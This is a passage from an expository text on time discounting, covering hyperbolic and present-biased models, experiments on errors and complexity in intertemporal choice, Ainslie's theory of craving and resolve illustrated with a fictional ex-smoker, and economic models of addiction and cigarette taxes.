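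which has constant discounting only when s = 1. When s is below 1, value falls steeply at first and slowly later, as it does with a hyperbola. When the researchers simulated choices from known parameter values and tried to recover them, they recovered k reasonably well but not s. Their result therefore can't tell us how far these 28 people were from constant discounting, and it is weak evidence for Samuelson's model.

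These comparisons score each model on the choices used to fit it, although Markman and colleagues used a criterion that estimates how well a model would predict new ones. *Money Earlier or Later?* (2015), by Keith Ericson, John White, David Laibson and Jonathan Cohen, tested models on choices held out from the fitting. Exponential and hyperbolic discounting both predicted these choices less accurately than rules with no discount function. One such rule adds up four weighted comparisons: how many dollars more the later option pays, how much more in proportion, how many days later it comes, and how much later in proportion. So the hyperbola does have an advantage over the exponential, but neither is the best available predictor of choices about money. When Markman and colleagues tested the same rule, however, it did worse than the scaled exponential, so the ranking may depend on the task.

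### Extra weight on the present

Economists more often use a simpler departure from exponential discounting, which Laibson made popular in *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting* (1997). A reward now has weight 1, and a reward t steps away has weight

D(t) = β · δ^t

Here δ is an exponential discount factor, and β, a number between 0 and 1, reduces the value of everything that isn't immediate by the same proportion. The person has a present bias if β is less than 1; otherwise the model is exponential discounting.

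The table compares a β-δ discounter (β = 0.8, δ = 0.99 per month) with a hyperbolic discounter (k = 0.25 per month). Each chooses between receiving $100 and receiving $110 a month later.

| Months until the $100 | β-δ: $100 | β-δ: $110 | Hyperbolic: $100 | Hyperbolic: $110 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 100.00 | 87.12 | 100.00 | 88.00 |
| 1 | 79.20 | 86.25 | 80.00 | 73.33 |
| 6 | 75.32 | 82.02 | 40.00 | 40.00 |
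| 12 | 70.91 | 77.22 | 25.00 | 25.88 |

The β-δ discounter and the hyperbolic discounter both take the $100 when it is immediate, and both plan to wait when it is a year away. The β-δ discounter switches to waiting as soon as the $100 is no longer immediate. Further delay makes no difference, because the later sum is then worth 1.089 times the earlier one however long the delay. The hyperbolic discounter's preference shifts gradually as the delay grows, reaching indifference at six months. An experimenter can separate the models by comparing choices with a front-end delay of one month and one of twelve months.

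The β-δ model is easy to work with because it changes only one thing about Samuelson's formula, but it fits long delays badly. If we choose β and δ to match exactly the answers Thaler's respondents gave for one month and one year, β is about 0.82 and value falls by a further 63% with each year of delay. A promise of $100 in ten years would then be worth less than a cent today, but the respondents treated it as worth $15.

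Dynamic inconsistency is also hard to test for in ordinary spending data. An observer sees what a person buys each month, but not what she would have committed to buying a month earlier. *Revealed Preferences for Dynamically Inconsistent Models* (2023) describes finding testable implications in such data as very challenging, and makes progress only by assuming several observations of the same person's spending path. This is one reason so much of the evidence comes from experiments.

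### Money is not consumption

A utility function applies to what people consume, but people may spend money on a different date from the one on which they receive it. Someone who can borrow and save at 5% should take whichever payment is worth more when discounted at 5%, then borrow or save to spend the money when she likes. Her choices would therefore reveal the interest rate available to her rather than how impatient she is to consume.

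If people did reason this way, though, they would not need $20 in a month to give up $15 today, because very few savings accounts pay the equivalent 345% a year. In *Arbitrage or Narrow Bracketing?* (2018), James Andreoni and colleagues also found evidence that people treat each question on its own, without comparing it to what they could earn or borrow elsewhere. The objection therefore doesn't explain people's answers, but it does show that the answers are only an indirect measure of how people feel about consuming things sooner or later.

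Because people can save money but not hours of work, Ned Augenblick, Muriel Niederle and Charles Sprenger used tedious tasks to study present bias in *Working over Time* (2015). Participants divided the tasks between dates some weeks ahead, then divided them again on the first working day. The same people also made choices about money. β, which equals 1 when there is no present bias, was about 0.97 for money and about 0.9 for work. Participants with more present bias about work were also more likely to want a commitment that prevented them from revising their plans.

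In a 2021 meta-analysis, Taisuke Imai, Tom Rutter and Colin Camerer collected 220 estimates of β from 28 articles, all from experiments in which people divide a budget between two dates. On average people were present-biased, and whether the reward was money or something else explained more of the variation between studies than any other factor. But they also found some selective reporting in favour of present bias, and correcting for it weakened the difference between money and other rewards.

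People also show this pattern with things they want right away. The lecture notes *Time Preferences* describe an experiment in which thirsty people chose between juice and twice as much juice five minutes later. When the smaller drink was available immediately, 60% chose it, but when both drinks were delayed by another 20 minutes, only 30% did. Juice in an experiment is hard to save or borrow against, so money markets can't explain the result.

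Doubt about whether the later payment will arrive is harder to remove. If a person thinks that the chance of getting paid falls with delay along a hyperbola, then she will discount hyperbolically even if she has no objection to waiting. The biologist Peter Sozou showed how such a belief could arise. Suppose that promises fail at some constant rate λ, but she doesn't know the rate and gives high values an exponentially decreasing probability, with mean k. The chance that the promise survives to time t is then

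∫ e^(−λt) · (1/k) · e^(−λ/k) dλ = 1 / (1 + kt)

A promise that has lasted for years is probably safe, so the risk per year seems to fall. Takahashi and colleagues asked students how sure they were of getting each payment. The students' confidence fell hyperbolically with delay, and those whose confidence fell faster also discounted delayed payments more. But a measure of how strongly each student marked down uncertain payments did not significantly correlate with this discounting, and the researchers concluded that caution about the future was not the whole explanation.

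### Changing one's mind for a good reason

The effort experiments have the advantage that time actually passes between the two choices. This matters because Halevy had already found that people's answers on one day didn't reliably predict whether they would later change their minds. But a change of mind doesn't prove time inconsistency either, because people learn things from one week to the next.

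The usual reply is that new information should be as likely to push people one way as the other. *Time Preferences* gives the example of someone who has just had a salad and so wants a burger today but a salad next week. Across many people such changes of taste should cancel out, but in experiments they tend to go in the same direction.

Strack and Taubinsky (2026), in *Dynamic Preference "Reversals" and Time Inconsistency*, show that this reply is too quick. Suppose that in January Mary chooses $110 on 8 February over $100 on 1 February. She has a one-in-ten chance of facing a large bill on the 8th, in which case she would much prefer the later payment. Otherwise she would slightly prefer the earlier one. Waiting is the better plan in January because it insures her against the bill. On 1 February she finds out whether the bill is coming, and if it isn't, she asks for the $100. An experimenter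 would see about ninety out of a hundred people like Mary switch to the earlier payment, even though none of them would be inconsistent.

Their general result is that, for single-peaked preferences, revised choices rule out time consistency only if the later ranking of some pair of options is always the reverse of the earlier one; ninety reversals in a hundred wouldn't be enough. Experimenters rarely see a ranking reverse every time, so they have to add assumptions about what people could have learned in the meantime.

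The same problem affects estimates of β from effort. Let a worker divide a job between today and next week, with costs θ₁·x² for doing a share x today and θ₂·(1 − x)² for the rest. If she chooses today, she sets

x / (1 − x) = β · E[θ₂] / θ₁

where E[θ₂] is her current expectation of next week's cost. Now suppose that she has no present bias, so β = 1. A week ago she expected both costs to be 1, and she planned to do half the work on each date. This morning she learns that next week will be either easy, with θ₂ = 0.5, or hard, with θ₂ = 1.5, each with probability one half. She does a third of the work today in the first case and 60% in the second. On average she does less than she planned, about 47%. An economist who took the average logarithm of x/(1 − x) and ignored the news would put β at 0.87.

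That is about as much present bias as the effort experiments usually find. The error can also go the other way. In Strack and Taubinsky's equation, the average revision combines β with the news about both costs, and uncertainty about how hard today's work will be makes a worker look less present-biased than she is. The example shows that the effort results need an assumption about news, not that they are wrong. A short gap between choices makes the assumption easier to accept. In Reddinger's (2025) experiment, workers divided a workload between two weeks, first two days before the first workday and then again on the day. Two days leave less time for surprises than several weeks, though a worker could still sleep badly in between. Strack and Taubinsky show that economists can identify inconsistency where they can put a price on people's preferences between the options, which shows how strong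 those preferences are as well as their order.

People may sometimes change their minds because they were unsure in the first place. Bulley and colleagues (2022) asked people how confident they were in choices between earlier and later rewards. People changed their less confident choices more often afterwards, and those choices were also easier to shift towards patience. The researchers didn't find that people were more confident after patient choices than impatient ones, as one would expect if immediate rewards tempted people into choices they knew to be weak. People were more confident when the two options were further apart in value to them.

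### Dividing the delay and changing the sum

Daniel Read found in *Is Time-Discounting Hyperbolic or Subadditive?* (2001) that people discount more over a delay when it is split into parts, which is hard to explain with any model discussed so far, including the hyperbola. For example, someone might accept 80% of a payment to have it six months sooner, whichever six months they are, and 75% to have it a year sooner. Applying the six-month discount twice would give 64% for the year.

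Under any discount function, whatever its shape, bringing a payment forward by a year in two six-month steps must change its value by the same factor as doing so in one step. If D gives a weight to each date, then moving the payment from month 12 to month 6 multiplies its value by D(6)/D(12), and moving it from month 6 to today multiplies it by D(0)/D(6). The D(6) cancels, leaving D(0)/D(12), which is the factor for the single step.

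Subadditive discounting, in which people discount more per month over shorter intervals, can look like hyperbolic discounting. Experimenters usually measure long delays from today, so rewards that are further away also involve longer intervals. The discount rate then seems to fall because the reward is further away, when it actually falls because the interval is longer. To separate the two explanations, Read compared intervals of equal length that started at different times. He found strong subadditivity and no sign that people were more patient about the later intervals.

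People also discount larger sums at lower rates. Thaler's respondents wanted $60 in a year instead of $15 now, which implies an annual rate of 139%, but they asked for only $350 instead of $250 and $4,000 instead of $3,000, which imply 34% and 29%. A discount function multiplies the utility of every sum by the same weight, so it can't produce this difference if utility is proportional to money. A fixed utility function could fit these answers if quadrupling $15 raised utility by the same proportion as increasing $3,000 by a third, but a theorist who chose the function for that purpose would need to show that it also predicts something else, such as choices between gambles.

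A simpler explanation is that people find these questions difficult and don't give proper weight to the length of the delay or the size of the sum.

### The same curve with no delay

In *Complexity and Time* (2024), Enke, Graeber and Oprea tested this idea by removing the delay. They asked people to value sums such as $50 reduced by 4% twelve times in a row, and paid out the result immediately. The question resembles one about $50 in twelve months, but it has a correct answer, 50 × 0.96¹², or about $30.64, and people's patience should not affect the answer they give.

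Five hundred people answered 18 questions of each kind, in random order. The researchers compared the two curves using only the kind each person saw first, so that habits from one kind couldn't carry over to the other. In the mirror questions, people undervalued sums that had shrunk a few times and overvalued sums that had shrunk many times. This hyperbolic pattern was nearly as strong as with real delays. The implied annual discount rate fell by 5.6 percentage points for each extra year of delay, and by 4.8 points for each extra twelve shrinkings.

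When the researchers fitted the β-δ model to the mirror answers, they got a δ of 0.96, the rate they had imposed, and a β of 0.85. Every payment in the task was immediate, so the β could not reflect present bias, although an economist would normally read 0.85 as clear evidence of it.

Suppose, for example, that Tom discounts future money at a steady 4% a month but can't work out what a delayed payment is worth to him now, so he averages the correct answer with a vague guess of half its face value. He says a payment is worth 73% of its face value if it is a month away, 56% if it is a year away and 27% if it is seven years away. An observer who took these answers literally would conclude that he discounts at 27% a month over one month, about 5% a month over a year and under 2% a month over seven years. Tom's preferences are exponential, so this apparent decline in his discount rate comes entirely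 from the guess.

People who made larger errors in the mirror questions also tended to discount more in the delay questions. Across matched pairs, the correlation was 0.34 after removing the effect of the question itself. That isn't high, but Enke and colleagues point out that it is close to the correlation between the same person's answers to the same delay questions several months apart. It is hard to see why time preferences would produce the link between mirror and delay answers, since the mirror questions involve no delay.

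In a separate experiment, the researchers asked 645 people questions about delays and how certain they were of each valuation. People answered some questions twice, and gave a different answer the second time in 60% of cases. The implied annual discount rate was 4.5 times as high at one month as at seven years when people expressed any doubt, but only twice as high when they expressed none. By comparing answers that showed neither doubt nor inconsistency with all the others, the researchers estimated that errors account for at least 90% of the fall in discount rates as delays lengthen. They found similar links in an experiment with real food delivery vouchers, which were valid for only a week, so people couldn't easily move the benefit to another date.

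In the final experiment, 302 people answered questions made deliberately harder by writing either the amounts of money or the delays as arithmetic. For example, $40 appeared as "$(4\*8/2)+(8\*9/2)-12". The time limit was 25 seconds. People became less certain and less consistent, and their discounting became more hyperbolic. Subadditivity also increased, and it appeared in the mirror questions too.

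One effect did not follow this pattern. When the researchers moved both payments four or six months into the future, the implied annual discount rate fell by three to four percentage points, as present bias or a hyperbola would predict. The equivalent change in the mirror questions raised the rate by about four points. The effect was no stronger among people who were uncertain or who had the harder questions. So the errors explain the curve but not this failure of stationarity, which was much smaller than the curve would suggest. Ainslie and Herrnstein had looked for the same effect in pigeons, and the complexity explanation does not account for their result.

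The same experiments give a reason to doubt that present bias produces the curve. In some questions the earlier payment was a month away. A β-δ discounter would then have applied β to both payments, so the answers should have followed an exponential curve. But the answers looked much the same as when the earlier payment was immediate.

### Whether the errors are errors

The estimate of 90% is the weakest part of the argument. It relies on the assumption that confident and consistent answers reveal a person's real preferences, but people can be confident and wrong. People with nearly exponential preferences might also find the questions easier, in which case confidence would be correlated with a flatter curve without causing it.

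Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, criticise the use of low confidence and mirror tasks to identify mistakes. In experiments with more than 4,000 people, they found that people often report low confidence because they can't be sure how a choice will turn out or because they are nearly indifferent, even though they don't think they have chosen badly. Some people failed to notice that the mirror tasks involved no risk, and most of the resemblance disappeared among those who understood the task.

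Their experiments were about gambles, not delays. In *A Note on "When Are Decisions Improvable?"*, Enke and Graeber (2026) repeated the survey about confidence with an extra question. In 74% of the answers that gave the unknown outcome as the main reason for doubt, participants said that it made the best choice harder to identify, which is what the confidence measure is supposed to detect. Enke and Graeber admit that their earlier work was sometimes imprecise about whether low confidence indicates a mistake. For discounting, they rely on agreement among four kinds of evidence: confidence, repeated questions, mirrors and added difficulty.

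A similar argument arose over Ryan Oprea's earlier mirror tasks, in which people valued a set of 100 boxes knowing that they would receive the average of the contents. Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu removed the 75% of participants who had made any error in the training questions, and found that the median answer of the rest was about right. Oprea (2025), in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, showed that this group's mean answer was still wrong in the predicted direction, and that their errors in the mirror tasks still correlated with their choices about real gambles. Both findings can be true, because the median can be correct even if a large minority err mostly in one direction.

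These criticisms probably weaken the results on delay less. People could easily mistake an average of 100 boxes for a lottery over 100 boxes, but "shrunk twelve times, paid today" does not sound much like "paid in a year", and the instructions repeated that payment was immediate. Adding arithmetic to the questions also changed people's answers, and this result doesn't depend on interpreting what they said about their confidence. However, the delay questions in the mirror experiment were hypothetical while the mirror questions paid real money, so the two differed in more than the delay.

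A choice may also fall somewhere between an error and a preference. Someone asked what $50 in seven years is worth to her today may have no settled answer, and her reply may be a guess. Enke and Graeber suggest a similar middle position for confidence in general, in which odd choices reflect imperfect information rather than mistakes or unusual preferences.

The money experiments establish that the valuations in people's answers fall steeply over short delays and slowly over long ones. This pattern appears in many countries and with several kinds of reward, and a fixed utility function with steady discounting and no allowance for error predicts it poorly. The experiments don't establish that people's preferences have the same shape, since Tom's answers would look hyperbolic too. Tom and a present-biased person should respond differently to help. A calculator would let Tom correct his answers,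 and he would have no reason to restrict his later choices. The present-biased person could see the correct figures, still take the money now, and wish the next day that she had been unable to take it.

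## A person who has quit and is tempted: Ainslie's theory of appetite and will

Nora smoked twenty cigarettes a day for ten years. In January she decided to stop, and she didn't smoke for nine weeks. Then a friend left an open packet on a café table and went to order. Nora hadn't thought about smoking all morning, but within a minute she could think of little else. She told herself that one wouldn't matter. By the end of the week she was smoking twenty a day again and wishing she had never started.

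A fixed utility function that ranks smoking against not smoking gets either January or March wrong. A hyperbolic discount function does better, because it predicts that a cigarette will become more attractive relative to its alternatives as it gets closer, as the small meal did for pigeons. But Nora had walked past a tobacconist every day for nine weeks. Nearness alone doesn't explain why she held out for so long, why the craving came on so fast, or why one cigarette led to twenty. Ainslie tries to explain all three with theories of appetite and willpower, which he derives from the hyperbola.

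### Two accounts of craving

On the view that Ainslie rejects, Nora is a steady planner who is overcome by a reflex. Ten years of smoking have linked the sight of a packet to nicotine, so seeing one triggers craving, much as a bell made Pavlov's dogs salivate. The craving temporarily raises the value of a cigarette. Suppose a cigarette is normally worth 4 to her and staying off them for the day is worth 6. If the packet adds 5 to the cigarette's value, she smokes. When the craving passes, the cigarette's value falls back to 4 and she regrets smoking it. This can happen even if she always discounts exponentially.

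Ainslie (2021), in *Willpower with and without effort*, cites evidence that arousal has this kind of effect. In some experiments, sexual arousal made people less patient even about money. But he doubts that arousal can be the general explanation. He points out that people also put off dull tasks, and choose a smaller, sooner sum of money over a larger, later one even when both are months away, and neither seems to involve appetite.

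Ainslie (2017) also doubts that craving is a reflex. He argues that pairing a packet with nicotine teaches Nora what to expect, but that something else must determine whether she craves. Conditioned responses often differ from the original response, and the same drug cue can bring on a slight high in one case and the start of withdrawal in another. Some responses grow stronger without any further pairing. Counter-conditioning, in which therapists try to break the link between the cue and the drug, doesn't stop addictive cravings from arising. These observations count against the simplest reflex theory, in which the cue comes to stand in for the drug. They are less of a problem for theories in which the body uses a cue to prepare for a drug, since preparing can mean counteracting the drug in advance.

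Ainslie proposes instead that craving is a behaviour, and that reward selects it as it selects other behaviours. He counts a behaviour as motivated if its expected consequences can lead it to replace other behaviours, whether or not the person can produce it at will. Craving makes the cigarette that follows more rewarding, so it is useful when a cigarette is likely and wasted when none will come. An open packet makes a cigarette more likely, so Nora starts to crave one. When she notices the craving, she takes it as a sign that she may give in, which makes a cigarette seem more likely still.

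A small invented model shows how this loop could turn a glance into an overwhelming urge. Let the packet produce 1 unit of craving by itself, and let the prospect of smoking add up to 5 more:

craving = 1 + 5 × (expected chance of smoking)

If each unit of craving raises Nora's estimate of the chance that she'll smoke by 10 percentage points, the loop settles at 2 units of craving and a 20% chance. At 15 points per unit, it settles at 4 units and 60%. At 20 points, both keep rising until she is certain she will smoke. If she is sure she won't smoke however strong the craving, it stays at 1 unit. So the same packet can cause little craving in one ex-smoker and overwhelming craving in another who is only slightly less sure of herself.

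Reuven Dar and colleagues studied smokers who had this kind of certainty. According to Ainslie's summary, Orthodox Jews who never smoke on the Sabbath and flight attendants who never smoke on board had strong urges at other times but none during those periods. In the flight study (2010), however, craving rose as landing approached, and it was higher at the end of a short flight than after the same number of hours on a long one. The prospect of the next cigarette can explain that difference, but time since the last one can't. A defender of conditioning could reply that the approach of landing has become a cue because a cigarette has so often followed it.

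An older experiment separated the effect of alcohol from the effect of believing one had drunk it. Alcoholic volunteers drank either alcoholic punch or an indistinguishable placebo. According to Ainslie (2013), in *Intertemporal Bargaining in Addiction*, the belief that they had drunk alcohol led to craving, but the alcohol itself did not. This counts against the idea that a single drink sets off an irresistible physical reaction. It doesn't show that reward selects the craving, since a belief could also trigger a conditioned response.

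### Is "appetite" too vague?

Readers often complain that Ainslie's notion of appetite is vague, and he uses the word in at least two ways. One is the sudden urge Nora feels when she sees the packet. The other is a capacity for enjoyment that builds up between occasions and runs down with consumption. Ainslie writes, "When you can consume rewards ad lib, the limiting factor is appetite." A person with a full larder can enjoy food only as much as their hunger allows, and heroin users sometimes go through withdrawal on purpose to restore the drug's effect.

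The second sense is precise enough for arithmetic. Ainslie assumes that appetite grows in a straight line until the person starts to consume, and that the reward then declines in a straight line to zero. The total reward from one occasion is therefore the area of a triangle. In his example, a person who consumes as soon as the discounted prospect beats the alternatives does so three times, with a starting height of 1.5 and a duration of 2.8:

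3 × ½ × 1.5 × 2.8 = 6.3

If something makes the person wait longer each time, the height and the duration both grow by half, but there is only time for two occasions:

2 × ½ × 2.25 × 4.2 = 9.45

A person who satisfies every slight appetite consumes seventeen times and gets a total reward of about 0.8. Waiting increases the total in this model because the reward from each occasion grows with the square of the wait. Ainslie chose the straight lines for simplicity, so the numbers illustrate his idea but aren't evidence for it.

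Ainslie treats appetites as separate if one can be satisfied without the other. A large dinner ends Nora's hunger but may leave her wanting a cigarette, so hunger and the craving for a cigarette are two appetites. This test doesn't work for the pleasures of imagination, which have a large role in his theory. He admits there is "no useful way to assess satiety for humor versus tragedy". So the complaint is fair when he applies the word to films, hobbies and sports teams, but much less fair when he applies it to tobacco.

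The claim that reward selects craving has a more serious difficulty. Ainslie defines reward as whatever makes the behaviours it follows more likely to recur. If a craving's recurrence is taken as proof that something rewards it, no recurring craving could count against the theory. Ainslie also has to explain why people keep choosing an experience as unpleasant as an unsatisfied craving. He suggests that such experiences, like an itch, contain very brief rewards followed by longer periods without reward, but alternate too fast to notice. Nobody has observed this alternation. The testable part of the theory is its prediction that craving should follow the expected chance of consumption, which the Sabbath and flight studies support.

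### Today's cigarette as evidence about tomorrow's

Ainslie describes two ways Nora could resist the packet once the craving has begun. One, which he calls suppression, is to look away from it and refuse to think about how good a cigarette would be. He thinks this takes effort and can't last, because sooner or later she will reconsider. The other, which he calls resolve, is to see today's choice as "a test case for a broader set of future choices". Resolve depends on a property of hyperbolic discounting that appears only when rewards are added together.

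Return to the choice between 4 units now and 10 units three steps later, with k = 1. For Nora, the 4 is a cigarette and the 10 is the benefit of getting through one temptation without smoking. Taken singly, the cigarette wins by 4 to 2.5. Now suppose that she faces the same choice every six steps, and that whatever she does this time she will do every time. She adds up the discounted values of all the rewards as they look from the present:

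| Choices in the series | All small | All large |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1 | 4.00 | 2.50 |
| 2 | 4.57 | 3.50 |
| 4 | 5.09 | 4.58 |
| 7 | 5.49 | 5.48 |
| 8 | 5.58 | 5.70 |

Summed over seven choices, the cigarettes are still worth slightly more than the larger, later rewards, but over eight they are worth less. Only the first cigarette is immediate. In each later pair both rewards are delayed, and the hyperbola is flatter there, so the difference in size matters more. As choices are added, the later pairs eventually outweigh the first. Adding up rewards this way doesn't change an exponential discounter's preference, because the larger reward is worth the same multiple of the smaller one in every pair, and therefore in the total.

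But Nora has a third option, which is to smoke now and abstain ever after. Over eight choices this is worth 4 + 3.20 = 7.20 to her, more than either of the others. Adding up rewards therefore isn't enough to make her abstain. She also needs a reason to think that she can't smoke this one cigarette and still keep to the rest of the plan. Ainslie proposes that she predicts her later choices from her present one. If she smokes today, she has less reason to believe that she will abstain tomorrow, so she loses some of the benefit she was expecting. He compares this to a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two people cooperate because each expects that cheating once will end the cooperation. Here Nora today is "bargaining" with Nora on later days. Later Noras can't punish her for smoking, but losing confidence that they will abstain has a similar effect.

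We can work out how much confidence has to be at stake. Let p be the chance that she will abstain on all the later occasions if she abstains now, and q the chance if she smokes now. To keep things simple, suppose that otherwise she smokes on all of them. Abstaining now costs her 4 − 2.5 = 1.5. Over eight choices, the later seven are worth 3.20 if she abstains and 1.58 if she smokes, a difference of 1.62. So she abstains today if

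(p − q) × 1.62 > 1.5

which requires a gap between p and q of about 93 percentage points. Few people could believe that so much depends on one cigarette. Over twenty choices, the difference in the later rewards is 2.50 and the gap need only be 60 points. Resolve works better with a long future in view.

Ainslie's theory can explain Nora's relapse. In February she thought she had a 95% chance of staying off cigarettes if she refused one and a 20% chance if she accepted, and with a gap of 75 points she refused. In the café she found an excuse: her friend had offered, it was a hard week, and nobody relapses over a single cigarette. If the excuse raised q, her estimated chance of staying off after accepting, to 90%, the gap was only 5 points, and she smoked. The next morning the excuse no longer convinced her. She now gave herself only a 40% chance of staying off even if she refused that day,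 against 5% if she smoked. The gap of 35 points was too small, so she smoked again.

Psychologists call this collapse after a single lapse the abstinence violation effect, and have described it in drinkers, dieters and smokers. The risk of such a collapse is also why Ainslie emphasizes excuses. A rule with a clear boundary, such as "not on weekdays", is easier to keep than "not too often" because it leaves less to argue about. In his view, an addict who has broken every rule she can think of is in a kind of bankruptcy, because she would no longer believe any promise she made to herself. Alcoholics Anonymous asks members to resolve to stay sober one day at a time, which he interprets as a way to restart the bargaining when they have little trust in themselves.

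One objection is that lung disease comes decades after the cigarettes that cause it, not as a separate penalty three steps after each one. Ainslie replies that a distant benefit can still be at stake in every choice, as long as the person sees each choice as evidence about whether she will get it. This reply is reasonable, but it means the regular series in the table is a simplification. We can't tell from the theory in advance how large Nora's stake is or which future choices she will count.

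Ainslie also relies on a thought experiment by his colleague John Monterosso. An angel tells a smoker who is trying to quit that she will smoke a pack a day from tomorrow, whatever she does now. She then has no reason to refuse today's cigarette. The same is true if the angel tells her that she will never smoke again after today. In the formula, p equals q in both cases, so the left-hand side is zero. Ainslie concludes that today's choice matters as a precedent.

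The conclusion goes a little too far. The thought experiment shows that today's choice matters through its connection with later smoking, but it leaves open whether that connection is self-prediction or nicotine. If one cigarette revived a physical craving that made the next one harder to refuse, the angel's promise would remove that danger too, and today's cigarette would again seem harmless.

### What happens when people choose in bundles

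Kirby and Guastello tested the arithmetic in *Making Choices in Anticipation of Similar Future Choices Can Increase Self-Control* (2001). Students chose between a smaller sum of money immediately and a larger sum a week later, and faced this choice five times, a week apart. They chose the larger sum more often when they had to decide for all five weeks at once. The effect was greater when the researchers offered pizza instead of money.

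Ainslie and Monterosso found the same effect in eight rats in *Building Blocks of Self-Control* (2003). The rats chose between 150 microlitres of sugar water after three seconds and 25 to 150 microlitres immediately. They were more willing to wait when each choice determined three drinks in a row.

These experiments show that summing the rewards changes preferences in the direction that hyperbolic discounting predicts. Resolve requires more, because nobody forces Nora to decide about all her future cigarettes at once. Kirby and Guastello therefore also tried only suggesting to students that their present choice might predict their later ones. Andre Hofmeyr and colleagues, including Ainslie, later made a similar comparison in smokers and non-smokers. Ainslie reports that the suggestion made people more patient, though less so than forcing them to choose for the whole series. This is the most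 direct support for self-prediction, but it is modest, and in 2021 Ainslie conceded that results from short series with small rewards "have not been dramatic".

There are other explanations. Five payments add up to a larger sum than one, and people discount larger sums at lower rates, as Thaler's respondents did. This would make people more patient about a bundle even if they discounted each sum exponentially. It is a less likely explanation for the rats' behaviour, since experimenters have generally not found that larger rewards make rats more patient. Students who hear that today's choice may predict later ones might also guess which answer the experimenter hopes for and give it.

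The bundling results also don't favour the hyperbola over present bias. Suppose that Nora gives every later reward 30% of its value, however long the delay. If she is offered 4 now or 10 later, she compares 4 with 3 and takes the small reward. If she has to choose for two such occasions at once, she compares 4 + 1.2 with 3 + 3 and takes the large rewards. Any model that gives the present extra weight predicts that bundling will help, because only the first reward in the series gets that weight.

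In 2019, Le Yaouanq and Schwardmann tested directly for self-prediction. Two hundred adults did a long, boring task in two sessions a week apart. Two days before each session, they said how much they intended to do and how much they thought they would really do. Before the first session, they also said how much they expected to revise these estimates afterwards. If people treat their own behaviour as evidence, they should have expected a poor first session to lower their forecast for the second, but they showed little sign of this. Ainslie replies that nobody had asked them to control themselves, so they probably didn't regard their intentions as resolutions. That may be right, but the evidence for his central mechanism is then still mostly thought experiments, lapses and the small effect of a suggestion.

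A further problem is that Ainslie can explain patience as easily as impatience. In some studies, about half of adults' choices fit exponential curves better than hyperbolic ones. Ainslie presumes that these adults began as hyperbolic discounters in childhood and learned to compensate. If so, adults' patient choices about money can't refute him, and he needs independent evidence of the compensation. *Is resolve mainly about resisting hyperbolic discounting?* (2021), a reply to his article, argues that he gives too much weight to delay as the problem that willpower solves. It adds that people also have to cope with uncertainty, and that cultures have developed ways of measuring risk to help them do so. Nora faced uncertainty too, since her excuse in the café depended partly on a guess about what one cigarette would do.

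### A stable utility function with a memory

Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy thought that economists could explain addiction without any inconsistency. In *A Theory of Rational Addiction* (1988), they made utility depend on past consumption as well as present consumption. A simple version is

value = u(c₀, S₀) + γ·u(c₁, S₁) + γ²·u(c₂, S₂) + …

where c is the amount smoked in each period and S is a stock of past smoking. Each period the stock loses a fixed fraction d and gains whatever the person smoked:

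next S = (1 − d) · S + c

A larger stock lowers the person's utility, because of poor health and tolerance, and raises the benefit of one more cigarette, because going without is now more unpleasant. Smoking today therefore makes smoking tomorrow more attractive, which makes the good addictive. Since the function u never changes and the discounting is exponential, Strotz's result implies that the smoker keeps to her plans unless she learns something new. She may be unhappy, but by her own judgment she would be unhappier if someone stopped her.

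Becker and Murphy's model predicts that smokers will respond to a cigarette tax before it takes effect. If a government announces in January that cigarettes will cost more from June, a smoker who looks only at the present does nothing until June. Becker and Murphy's smoker cuts down in January, because every cigarette she smokes now will make her want more when they are expensive. The model also predicts that the response to a permanent price rise will grow over time, as the stock of past smoking runs down. Becker, Michael Grossman and Murphy found this growing response in American data in 1994. They estimated that a permanent 10% price rise reduced smoking by 4% in the short run and 7.5% in the long run.

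Estimates of this kind need care because the standard statistical test tends to make any good whose sales change slowly from year to year look rationally addictive. In *An Empirical Analysis of Milk Addiction* (2004), Christopher Auld and Paul Grootendorst applied the test to total sales of ordinary foods and found that milk, eggs and oranges also appeared to be rationally addictive.

Jonathan Gruber and Botond Köszegi ran a better test in *Is Addiction "Rational"?* (2001). They looked at tax increases that American states had passed but not yet put into effect, and found that smokers did look ahead to the higher price. This counts against any theory in which smokers respond only to cues and cravings, but it doesn't show that their preferences are consistent over time. Gruber and Köszegi added present bias to Becker and Murphy's model, and the smoker in their version still cuts down when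 she hears about a future tax. She also plans to quit next month, then puts it off again when the month comes.

The two models differ on help with quitting. In both, Nora might buy nicotine patches, which make stopping less unpleasant. Only a present-biased Nora who foresees her own weakness would pay to have someone punish her for smoking. Becker and Murphy's smoker has no reason to, since she discounts exponentially.

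Xavier Giné, Dean Karlan and Jonathan Zinman offered smokers in the Philippines a penalty of this kind. *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is* (2010) describes a savings account into which smokers deposited money for six months before taking a urine test for nicotine. They got the money back if they passed; otherwise it went to charity. Of the smokers offered the account, 11% opened one. The offer raised the share who passed the test by 3 percentage points compared with a control group, and the difference remained in a surprise test at twelve months.

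The 11% are hard to explain with Becker and Murphy's model. The other 89% could be consistent, present-biased without realising it, or unwilling to risk their savings. The result shows that some smokers want to restrict their later choices, but we can't use it to estimate what share are inconsistent.

The right cigarette tax depends on which model describes smokers. If they are consistent, the tax should cover only the harm they do to other people. If they are present-biased, it can also help them follow their own plans. Gruber and Köszegi estimated that this second reason justified at least an extra dollar of tax per pack. We can't tell which tax is right from how smokers respond to prices, since both models predict the same responses.

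The present-biased Nora can control herself only with outside help, such as taxes and deposits. Ainslie's Nora can also control herself by treating each cigarette as a precedent. His theory can therefore explain why many people quit without any outside commitment, which is harder to explain with Gruber and Köszegi's simple model.

### Do steep discounters smoke more?

If discounting leads people to smoke, then people who discount steeply in an experiment should be more likely to smoke and more likely to relapse. Story, Vlaev and colleagues (2014), in *Does temporal discounting explain unhealthy behavior?*, reviewed 112 studies that compared people's discount rates with their health or habits. For addictive drugs the answer was mostly yes. They cite a meta-analysis that expresses the difference between users and others in standard deviations of the discounting measure:

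| Group compared with non-users or controls | Difference in discounting |
|---|---:|
| Alcohol-dependent people | 0.50 |
| Smokers | 0.57 |
| Opiate-dependent people | 0.76 |
| Stimulant-dependent people | 0.87 |

If the scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, a difference of 0.57 means that a randomly chosen smoker discounts more steeply than a randomly chosen non-smoker about 66% of the time. For stimulants the figure is about 73%. Knowing someone's discount rate would therefore help only a little in guessing whether they smoke.

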